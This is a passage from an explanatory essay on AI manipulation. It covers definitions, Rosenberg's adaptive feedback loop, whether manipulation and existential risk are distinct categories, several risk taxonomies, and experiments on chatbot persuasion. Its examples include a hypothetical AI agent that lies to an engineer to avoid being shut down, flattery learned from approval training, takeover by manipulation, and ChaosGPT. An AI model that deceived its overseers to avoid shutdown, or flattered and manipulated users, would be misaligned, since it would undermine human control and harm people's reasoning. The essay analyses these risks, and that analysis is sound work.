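Carroll and colleagues don't combine the axes into a strict definition. They think covertness is probably necessary, although Klenk's examples give reason to doubt this. They find problems with requiring any of the other three, though without a harm requirement, a maths program that chooses the order of exercises to change what pupils understand could count as manipulative. The axes are more useful for identifying what to fix. The fitness company could stop rewarding renewals, which would remove an incentive, or tell users what it trained the chatbot to do, which would reduce covertness.

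### Process harm and outcome harm

Suppose the woman had rolled her eyes and cancelled anyway. Akbulut and colleagues would say the chatbot's reply still caused process harm, the harm of trying to get around someone's ability to reason. It would not have caused outcome harm, which requires the attempt to change what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them.

A definition based only on outcomes can therefore miss failed attempts. If the guilt-inducing reply goes to 100 users and works on two of them, harming them, only those two cases count as manipulation under such a definition. Anyone who wants to know how the system behaves should count all 100, because the chatbot did the same thing each time and a slightly better version of the reply might work on many more people. The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem, because its ban on manipulative techniques covers those likely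 to cause significant harm as well as those that do.

Developers also need to test a system before release, when it hasn't yet affected the public. They can observe the model's behaviour at that stage, but they can't ethically cause serious harm to volunteers to see whether the manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measured the two kinds of harm separately, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

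The researchers used propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative cues, as a proxy for process harm. In one condition they gave the model a covert goal and told it to use such cues to pursue it. In another they gave it the covert goal without telling it to manipulate, and instructed it not to deceive. Their proxy for outcome harm was efficacy, the change in participants' beliefs and behaviour compared with people who read information cards instead of talking to the model. They call this *persuasive* efficacy because a participant might have changed her mind in response to a good argument. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a developer who measures only one may learn little about the other.

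These measures are more practical than the definition behind them. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but counting manipulative cues in a transcript can't establish whether they were deliberate. Some philosophers would also deny that every manipulative process is harmful. Shlomo Cohen counts small social tactics, such as calming a nervous guest, as manipulation and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. A more common view is that manipulation is usually wrong to some degree, but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong, as when an interrogator tricks a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

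### Rosenberg's feedback loop

The fitness chatbot's remark about children could have been printed on a form. The manipulation problem that worries Rosenberg depends on what happens after the user answers. He breaks it into a cycle:

1. **Influence.** The system says something meant to move the user towards a goal. The fitness chatbot mentions her children.
2. **Sense the reaction.** She writes that this is none of its business, and the system detects annoyance. With a microphone and a camera it could also use her tone of voice, facial expression and even the size of her pupils.
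3. **Adjust.** The system drops the guilt, apologises, and offers a half-price month that ends tonight.
4. **Repeat.** She hesitates, so it asks what she would have to hear to stay.

Rosenberg compares this with a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and a controller turns the heating up or down until the room reaches that temperature. In the conversation, the user takes the place of the room. The system measures her reactions and changes its tactics until she does what a third party, such as a company or a state, wants. It can also keep records between conversations and learn whether facts, emotional appeals or appeals to her insecurities influence her most. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that a recommendation system can't make someone addicted in a single step but might do so over many.

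Rosenberg admits that this sequence is ordinarily called a conversation. A good teacher follows it too when she explains fractions, sees a puzzled face and tries again with a cake. The loop makes influence more effective whether the influence is honest or not, so it does not define manipulation. Klenk's definition helps to separate honest influence from dishonest influence, because the teacher changes her explanation to show the pupil the reasons, while the fitness chatbot keeps whatever works.

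A thermostat works the same way no matter who set the temperature. In Rosenberg's diagram, the goal comes from a sponsor or a government, but the loop would work just as well with a goal that the system acquired in training and nobody chose.

### Applying the definitions

Only some cases of AI manipulation involve both a person who intends to manipulate and an AI system that serves that purpose, though the common phrase "AI used for manipulation" implies both.

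| Case | Where the goal comes from | Hidden from the user? | Does "AI used for manipulation" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A covert sales agent | A company | Yes | Yes |
| An accurate but one-sided political chatbot | A campaign | Only if the campaign conceals its role | Sometimes |
| A flattering model trained on user approval | A side effect of training | Partly | Poorly |
| A system that manipulates for goals of its own | The system | Usually | No |

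A sales chatbot that pretends to be a friend is a clear case of both manipulation and misuse. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that poses as a fellow traveller, befriends people planning a holiday and steers them towards the company's hotels. The company intends this influence and hides it, misleads people about who is advising them, and doesn't care whether the friendship shows them any reason to choose its hotels. Philosophers who disagree about whether guilt trips are manipulative can agree that this chatbot is.

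A political chatbot that gives only true facts in favour of one candidate is harder to judge. If the campaign's name is at the top of the screen, voters can treat it like a leaflet and look elsewhere for the other side. If the campaign presents it as a neutral guide, voters will infer from its silence that the candidate has no failures, and the true statements will mislead them in the same way as the true stories about plane crashes. Akbulut and colleagues did not treat one-sidedness as manipulation in itself, since even the information cards in their control condition favoured one option. Under Klenk's test, the answer depends on the campaign's attitude. The campaign is manipulating voters if it would have used anything that won votes, but not if it chose the facts to show them good reasons, even if the chatbot's text is identical in both cases.

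Flattery is the borderline case of manipulation. Many developers train language models partly on human approval. People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Carroll and colleagues argue that without other constraints, such training probably gives a model an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulative ones. They suggest that models may sound authoritative even when wrong because a confident tone fooled raters.

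Imagine such a model tells a novelist that his weak manuscript is brilliant, and he spends his savings publishing it. The model had an incentive to flatter him, and the flattery has damaged his judgement of his own work. He may notice the praise without knowing why he is getting it. But it is unclear whether the model planned anything or simply acquired a habit, and the developer wanted useful answers. This is probably not manipulation on an account like Noggle's, which requires intentional influence. However, DarkBench, a set of tests for manipulative design, includes this sort of flattery under its technical name, sycophancy.

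If a company discovers the flattery and keeps it because flattered customers stay longer, it has at least Baron's combination of aim and recklessness, and the phrase "AI used for manipulation" starts to fit, even if the model's answers haven't changed. Until then, the flattery is better described as misalignment, since the system pursues approval while its developer intends something else.

Suppose an AI agent has acquired an aim its developers never gave it, and being switched off would interfere with that aim. It tells the engineer on duty that a shutdown tonight would destroy a hospital's records. This is false, but she believes it and waits. The agent has manipulated her under the short definition, because it has intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense and its false warning undermined her reasoning as much as a colleague's lie would have. This is so even though nobody is using the AI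 to manipulate anyone, and the victim is the person nominally in charge of it. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a human mind would have to call this something else, perhaps "manipulation-like" influence.

Classifications of AI risk can obscure this case. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. The covert sales agent belongs under malicious use. The agent that talks an engineer out of shutting it down is also manipulating her, but it fits better under loss of control because no malicious user is involved.

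## Whether the two categories exclude each other

If the AI agent that lied to the engineer went on to gain permanent control over humanity's future by deceiving enough people, its takeover would be both manipulation and an existential catastrophe. So if such a takeover is possible, at least one danger belongs to both categories, and the distinctness claim is false.

The two categories overlap because existential risk is defined by outcome and manipulation by method. Similarly, a fire brigade might record whether a fire was electrical and whether it killed anyone, and a fire can be electrical, fatal, both or neither.

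Safety engineers often ask these questions separately. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes harms from risk sources, the things that can cause them. It lists persuasion as a risk source, alongside deception, and covers effects on society in a different chapter.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, observes that most discussions treat existential and social risks as "separate and distinct categories", and that people typically separate them by scope and severity. She lists manipulation as a social risk. But if severity is the dividing line, a manipulation campaign with terrible enough consequences would count as an existential risk, even if it used the same methods as a less harmful campaign.

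### Four cases

| | Works by manipulating people | Works without manipulating anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential** | An AI system manipulates people into giving it permanent control | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| **Not existential** | A chatbot talks someone into a bad investment | A biased hiring tool rejects qualified applicants |

A takeover by manipulation could begin with ordinary fraud. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that convinces people to transfer property to entities it controls. A court could reverse one such transfer. The result would be existential only if the AI gained so much power that nobody could ever take that power back. The definitions of the two categories alone can't rule this out. Someone might still argue that the categories are distinct because no AI could gain that much power by manipulating people,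 but that argument would need evidence about persuasion.

The virus can spread without manipulation because it infects people whatever they believe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Hendrycks et al. fear that similar methods could produce deadlier pathogens. They put the Black Death's toll at 200 million, equivalent to four billion people today, but even that plague was not existential. The virus would move to the left-hand column if the terrorists could get their materials only by having a chatbot trick a laboratory worker.

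The investment chatbot might befriend a retired teacher and persuade her to put her savings into a worthless cryptocurrency. This could ruin her life, but it would not threaten humanity's future. Much larger harms also fall short of being existential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies risks by cause and, separately, by severity. It lists targeted misinformation among the harms to individuals and communities, and the collapse of democratic institutions under AI-powered disinformation among catastrophic risks.

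Kasirzadeh suggests that smaller harms might also matter by gradually weakening institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Manipulation could then contribute to an existential catastrophe without any single act of manipulation being one. This possibility counts more against the independence claim than against the distinctness claim, since it concerns what manipulation might cause.

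The biased hiring tool belongs to neither category. It might learn from a company's old decisions to reject people from one ethnic group, without speaking to them or trying to change what anyone thinks. Such tools could still do great harm. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a scenario in which employers use an algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some begin to steal. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and those arrests lead the algorithm to predict even higher risks of arrest. A regulator concerned only with existential risk and manipulation would miss this harm.

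### Who directs the harm

People who use the two-category framing often also assume that an AI system would pursue existential harm on its own, while a person would use AI to manipulate others. Treating who is responsible as a separate question gives eight cases. The cases in bold are the ones people usually have in mind when they use this framing.

| | A person directs the harm | The AI system directs the harm |
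|---|---|---|
| Existential, by manipulation | A dictator uses AI to control a population's beliefs permanently | **An AI talks people into giving it permanent control** |
| Existential, without manipulation | A terrorist uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone | **An AI seizes permanent control by hacking** |
| Not existential, by manipulation | **A fraudster uses a chatbot to sell a bad investment** | An email assistant learns to make its users anxious |
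| Not existential, without manipulation | An employer tells a hiring tool to reject older applicants | A hiring agent rewarded for speed learns to discard unusual applications |

The usual framing has no name for five of the eight cases. The dictator case is especially important because it could make the distinctness claim false even if every AI system always did exactly what its user wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that persuasive AI, combined with surveillance and autonomous weapons, might let a small group keep control of society permanently, which would be both manipulation and an existential catastrophe.

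The terrorist's virus is easy to overlook for a different reason. If "existential risk" means only AI takeover, the virus fits no category except perhaps misuse, which also includes investment fraud.

The email assistant, from another story in *TASRA*, suggests replies and privately explains them. When Julia invites the user to a party, for example, it suggests accepting but arriving late, and adds that there is no need to mention his earlier plans with Kevin because Julia might be jealous. Users send more of its suggestions when they are nervous, so it learns to make them nervous. Over several years, many people become anxious about writing to each other and quick to take offence, which the company never wanted.

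Hinton's division between misuse and takeover covers more of the table, because misuse includes everything in the left-hand column. But the email assistant and the hiring agent don't clearly fit either category, because they cause harm that nobody intended and that falls far short of a takeover.

Sometimes neither a person nor an AI system directs the harm. The hiring tool that copies a company's old decisions may have no aim that conflicts with its employer's, and the employer may not know that it discriminates. Critch and Russell describe an existential version of the same problem, which they call the "production web". Competition drives companies to automate until they can trade with one another without human involvement. Together they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, but no single company is responsible and people can no longer stop them. In Slattery and colleagues' database,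 about a fifth of the risks they could classify by cause had descriptions that didn't clearly blame either people or AI.

### Whether a rough division is still useful

Categories can overlap and still be useful. A defender of the two-category framing could accept that a takeover by manipulation belongs to both, but reply that most dangers belong to only one. A typical existential risk might differ from a typical case of manipulation in its cause, its timing, the evidence for it and the remedy. If so, a regulator who knew a danger's category would know a good deal about how to deal with it.

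Existential risk and manipulation can each result from misuse or misalignment, so their causes don't separate them. The typical causes do differ, since a fraudster misuses AI to run the investment scam, while a takeover comes from a misaligned system's own aims. But the virus is an existential risk that comes from misuse, and the email assistant's manipulation comes from misalignment.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give another reason for caution, because people often look only at the last cause before the harm. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the brake because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors and wanted to impress a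 new chief executive. Similar pressure could lead one company to reward its chatbot for keeping users anxious and another to release an AI that seeks power, so the same underlying cause could produce both manipulation and a takeover.

Timing is a weaker basis for the division. Manipulation is already happening and a takeover is not, but "near-term" and "long-term" can mean several things. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) distinguish between how advanced an AI system is, when its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A present-day chatbot, for example, could have a long-term effect by helping bring to power a government that lasts for a century.

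People also began trying to cause existential harm with AI long before AI was capable of it. One month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project turned the model into an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to "destroy humanity". Hendrycks and colleagues report that it collected research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but couldn't plan well enough to do more. The danger from attempts like this therefore depends on how quickly AI improves. So does the danger from manipulation, since AI's ability to manipulate will not stay at its present level while its other abilities advance.

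The difference in evidence is the most convincing of the four. Researchers can interview scam victims or run experiments with thousands of volunteers, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Nobody can study past cases of human extinction, and Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe to build better safeguards. Even this difference depends on the outcome, not on whether manipulation is involved. Researchers have no more direct evidence about a permanent dictatorship based on AI propaganda than about a permanent takeover by an AI.

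Some evidence also bears on both categories. A test of whether a model can trick people into giving it passwords is relevant both to fraud and to whether an AI could get into systems its developers wanted to keep it out of. A high score would remove one reason for thinking a takeover impossible, but it would not show that one was likely, because the AI would also need a reason to attempt it and some way to keep the power it gained.

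The remedies for the two categories overlap even more. Against misuse, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend checking customers' identities and limiting who can use dangerous systems. These measures would do little about an AI with harmful aims of its own, which calls for more technical research into making models honest and understanding how they work internally. But this difference in remedies is again between misuse and misalignment, rather than between manipulation and existential risk. An honest model would be harder to use for investment fraud and less likely to gain power through deception. To guard against AI systems that escape control, Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose training them never to make threats, so that they are less able to manipulate people.

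Two existential risks can also need different remedies. Monitoring wastewater might reveal a new virus, but not an AI planning a takeover. A remedy for one risk could even make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands could make it harder for terrorists to design a virus, but Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that it could also help a government establish permanent totalitarian rule.

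The rough division of AI dangers into existential risk and manipulation works for comparing a takeover with an investment scam, but it is a poor guide to other cases. "Existential" means that people must prevent the danger because they won't be able to repair the damage afterwards, while "manipulation" describes how a danger works. A regulator needs both kinds of information about each danger and would lose one by choosing a single category.

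Critch and Russell argue that a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful ways to intervene. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month, for example, would put each harm in exactly one group but would be useless. The two-category framing does poorly at revealing new risks because it draws attention away from the virus and the dictator.

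### Other ways to classify the dangers

Other researchers have sorted AI dangers in ways that don't require a choice between existential risk and manipulation.

| Classification | What it sorts by | Where manipulation goes | Where takeover goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident or the structure of the situation | Misuse, in their example of political deepfakes | Not named, but probably accident |
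| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures or rogue AI | Malicious use and rogue AI | Mainly rogue AI |
| Critch and Russell | Who is accountable, and whether they acted together and deliberately | Several types, depending on what the developer or user intended | Shared responsibility or unexpectedly bad effects |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Human or AI, intentional or not, before or after release | Depends on the case | Usually AI, after release |
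| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Type of hazard or harm | At least five subdomains | AI with conflicting goals, and dangerous capabilities |

Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure because misuse and accident left out cases in which nobody behaves badly and nothing malfunctions. They give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables, according to one interpretation, made war more likely by forcing governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. AI might similarly make a country fear for its nuclear weapons and attack first. However, structure overlaps with the other two categories. Market pressure helped cause the Uber crash, which was also an accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that one could reserve the term for cases where structural causes are especially important, but that the category would then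 have vague boundaries.

"Accident" is also an awkward word for a takeover that a developer could have foreseen. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took the post to mean that much of the existential risk might come from negligence, which is neither intended nor quite an accident. Another, Rohin Shah, replied that the word "accident" doesn't excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

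Hendrycks and his co-authors discuss manipulation twice because people and AI systems could both use it. A government might spread personalised propaganda, or a rogue AI might play countries off against each other, as the conquistadors did with rival factions. Takeover also falls under more than one of their categories. Someone might release an AI with orders to seize power, or competing companies might gradually hand control to AI systems.

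In Critch and Russell's scheme, the same manipulative message can belong to different types depending on what the people behind it knew and wanted. The anxious email assistant is an example of effects worse than its developer expected. In another of their stories, a company's automated testing learns to make users create problems for each other that only the company's products can solve. Some employees complain, but the company carries on because it is making money, so this is wilful indifference. If a criminal altered a therapy program to cause psychological trauma, that would be deliberate weaponisation. These distinctions would help a court decide whom to hold responsible, but they would be little help in predicting how bad the harm might become.

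Slattery and colleagues' MIT AI Risk Repository is much larger than the other schemes, with 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications and similar documents in its March 2026 edition. Each risk can have one label for its cause and another for its domain, and the domains may overlap. An investment scam would be labelled an intentional human act after release, in the domain of malicious use. A takeover would usually be labelled an act by an AI after release, in the domain of AI safety failures. Manipulation appears under political influence, fraud, overreliance on AI, AI systems with conflicting goals, and dangerous capabilities. The dangerous capabilities category makes the overlap explicit, because a malicious person or a misaligned AI could use the same ability to manipulate.

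The repository does not record how severe or likely each risk is. A reader looking for existential risks would have to judge the severity of each entry, and could then check which of the existential ones also involve manipulation.

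## How strongly AI systems influence people now

An AI system that tried to gain power by manipulating people would have to be good at changing their minds, and so would a chatbot that a government used for propaganda. Researchers usually measure this ability in online experiments. They ask volunteers how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, have them chat with a language model instructed to change their minds, and then ask again. A control group talks about something else or has no conversation. If average agreement ends up at 60 among people who talked to the persuasive model and 50 in the control group, the effect is ten percentage points. That doesn't mean 10% of people changed sides, because many might have moved only a little.

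### Conversations about politics

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the last of three experiments, commercial models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3 moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

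The researchers also changed the models and their instructions to see what made them persuasive.

| Change | Average gain |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different further training | 3.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models only) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
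| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 points |
| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their own experiences, worked worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. The number of checkable claims the model made mattered most, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying doesn't seem to explain the models' persuasiveness, since one model that was told to make information up became less accurate but not measurably more persuasive.

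Hackenburg and his co-authors estimated that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move people by 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises similar experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran around real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai contrast this with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one point. The comparison is loose, because someone can move three points on a scale of preference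 and still vote the same way.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports shifts of up to ten points. Scientific American puts the samples at about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. In Massachusetts, chatbots moved opinions by at least ten points on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Rand suggested that Americans already knew a great deal about Harris and Trump, whereas Canadian campaigns start only shortly before the vote. That would fit the British results, since a chatbot that persuades by giving information can tell more that is new to people who know less.

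### AI against human persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI's persuasiveness with that of paid humans. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. A random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

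Quiz takers chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85% when a human did. They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% when a human did. The 46% includes people who would have answered wrongly anyway, but Claude's deceptive arguments did lower accuracy compared with people who took the quiz alone. Unlike the human persuaders' influence, Claude's faded as the quiz went on, perhaps because people trust an AI less once they have caught it giving bad advice.

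The human persuaders in that experiment were ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

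The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in less than a second. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words every minute and a half, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its advantage thus seems to come from how much it can say rather than from unusual insight into people.

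In another experiment, people who had talked to an AI or a canvasser could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's effect on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

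*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies, some of which had found language models at least as persuasive as people and others less persuasive. Differences in context explained much of the disagreement. The newer experiments show that AI can be more persuasive than experts in text conversations with strangers, but not that it would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

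### The Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulation specifically, in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The studies covered three topics (public policy, finance and health) in the US, the UK and India. About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as guilt or false urgency. Another third talked to a model with the same goal but no such instructions, and the rest read information cards.

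In the finance study, for example, participants each divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They then discussed the choice with the model for at least five exchanges while it promoted one of the funds. Afterwards they divided the money again, and could ask to see a financial adviser or invest a real $1 bonus in their chosen strategy. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could ask for a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial. The funds, campaign groups and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

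The table gives the share of people in each group who did what the cards or the model promoted, pooled across the three countries. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the other side. "Strengthened view" covers people who started neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | AI without instruction to manipulate | AI with instruction to manipulate |
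|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance:** changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health:** changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
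| Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI changed beliefs much more than behaviour. In finance, talking to it nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides, but raised the share who invested their bonus by only about a fifth. The differences in donations, requests for advisers and supplement trials were small enough to be due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can sound more dramatic than percentages. In finance, the AI instructed to manipulate raised the share of people whose view strengthened from 17% to 49%. The share slightly less than tripled, while the odds ratio was 4.76.

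The effects also depended heavily on the topic. On health, the AI without manipulation instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they looked like reviews from other users. The cards in every study favoured one option, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material. It would underestimate how much the AI influences people compared with giving them no information at all.

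People in India responded differently from people in the US and the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, participants in India were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act. A company that tested only whether a chatbot changed Americans' opinions could therefore miss much of its effect in India.

#### Why more manipulation did not reliably mean more influence

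The researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and 8.8% when it did not. The instructions more than tripled the share of replies with these cues but had little or no effect on how many people changed sides (49% with the instructions and 46% without, not a significant difference).

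One possible explanation is that ordinary arguments accounted for most of the persuasion in both groups, as in the British experiments. Another is that some cues backfired. People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to adopt it where the model blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the differences. Gemini might have used guilt mostly on people who were already resisting it, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

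The count of cues is also rough. The language model that counted them agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set of deliberately difficult examples, and errors like these could hide a real link. The instruction to manipulate did have an effect on health topics, where it raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, although the researchers did not count cues there.

### Which studies measured manipulation

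Most of these experiments measured persuasion. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, attributes the political results to the number of factual claims the models made, not to psychological manipulation.

| Study | What the AI changed | Evidence about manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political opinions | Indirect, from inaccurate claims |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Candidate preferences | Indirect, from inaccurate claims |
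| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political opinions and donations | Indirect, from inaccurate claims |
| Liu and colleagues | Quiz answers | Direct, from arguments for answers the persuader knew were wrong |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs and behaviour | Direct, from cues in the policy conversations |

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Lin's participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. The chatbot was also told to stick to facts, so this was close to rational persuasion. But a chatbot can undermine someone's reasoning without guilt trips. In the 2026 contest with experts, people were almost completely unable to tell whether their partner was making inaccurate claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A person who hears 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check them all. Whether giving someone more claims than they can check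 counts as manipulation depends on the definition. It would under Klenk's if whoever set up the chatbot didn't care whether the claims were true.

Flattery, the borderline case of manipulation, may affect people's enjoyment of a conversation more than their opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked aloud with a language model about feminism. The model flattered or accommodated almost everyone, which affected how people felt about the conversation but was not associated with changes of opinion. Flattery could still have effects that a single conversation doesn't reveal, such as making people come back more often.

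### Personalisation

In his warning about a heat-seeking missile, Rosenberg assumes that a chatbot with a profile of its user will be far more persuasive than one without. Studies of whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive have produced conflicting results. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that political advertisements worked better when they matched the reader's personality, and Sandra Matz and colleagues reported similar results for messages that a language model wrote to fit people's psychological profiles. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. In the large British experiments, tailoring added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one point.

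Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "personalised". Simchon and Matz matched messages to personality, while the British researchers mostly used people's existing opinions, age, gender and politics. Sample size also matters, because a study with tens of thousands of responses can detect a gain of half a point that a smaller one would miss. More fundamentally, tailoring helps only if different people respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that researchers dispute this, although most of them think microtargeting works.

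Conversation might also make a profile less useful. A chatbot that asks why someone opposes a tax learns the objection directly and can answer it, so knowing the person's age or party adds little. If so, the British results support Rosenberg's idea that conversation strengthens AI influence, but not his emphasis on personal data. However, Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

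### What happens outside the laboratory

People in these experiments discussed topics the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, in August and September 2026, some of these people used a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. This version was supposed to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

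| | Shift on a five-point scale | Shift in support for $1,500 a month, as if in a ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.05 points | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.49 points | 21 percentage points |

Hidden persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities, the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The arguments were also much weaker as passing remarks, such as in a chat about household budgets, than in a full discussion. People who encountered them moved only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation.

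Users also rated the secretly persuasive assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to detect. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and the behaviour quickly became public.

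Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's and Lin's probably overstate the danger to democracy. Their own experiment might understate it, because they gave the assistant cautious instructions and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. But they also paid people to use the assistant and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, which could have made the effect larger. The experiment is good evidence against the specific fear that a company could swing an election by quietly adding a few lines to its chatbot's instructions.

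#### Elections and influence campaigns

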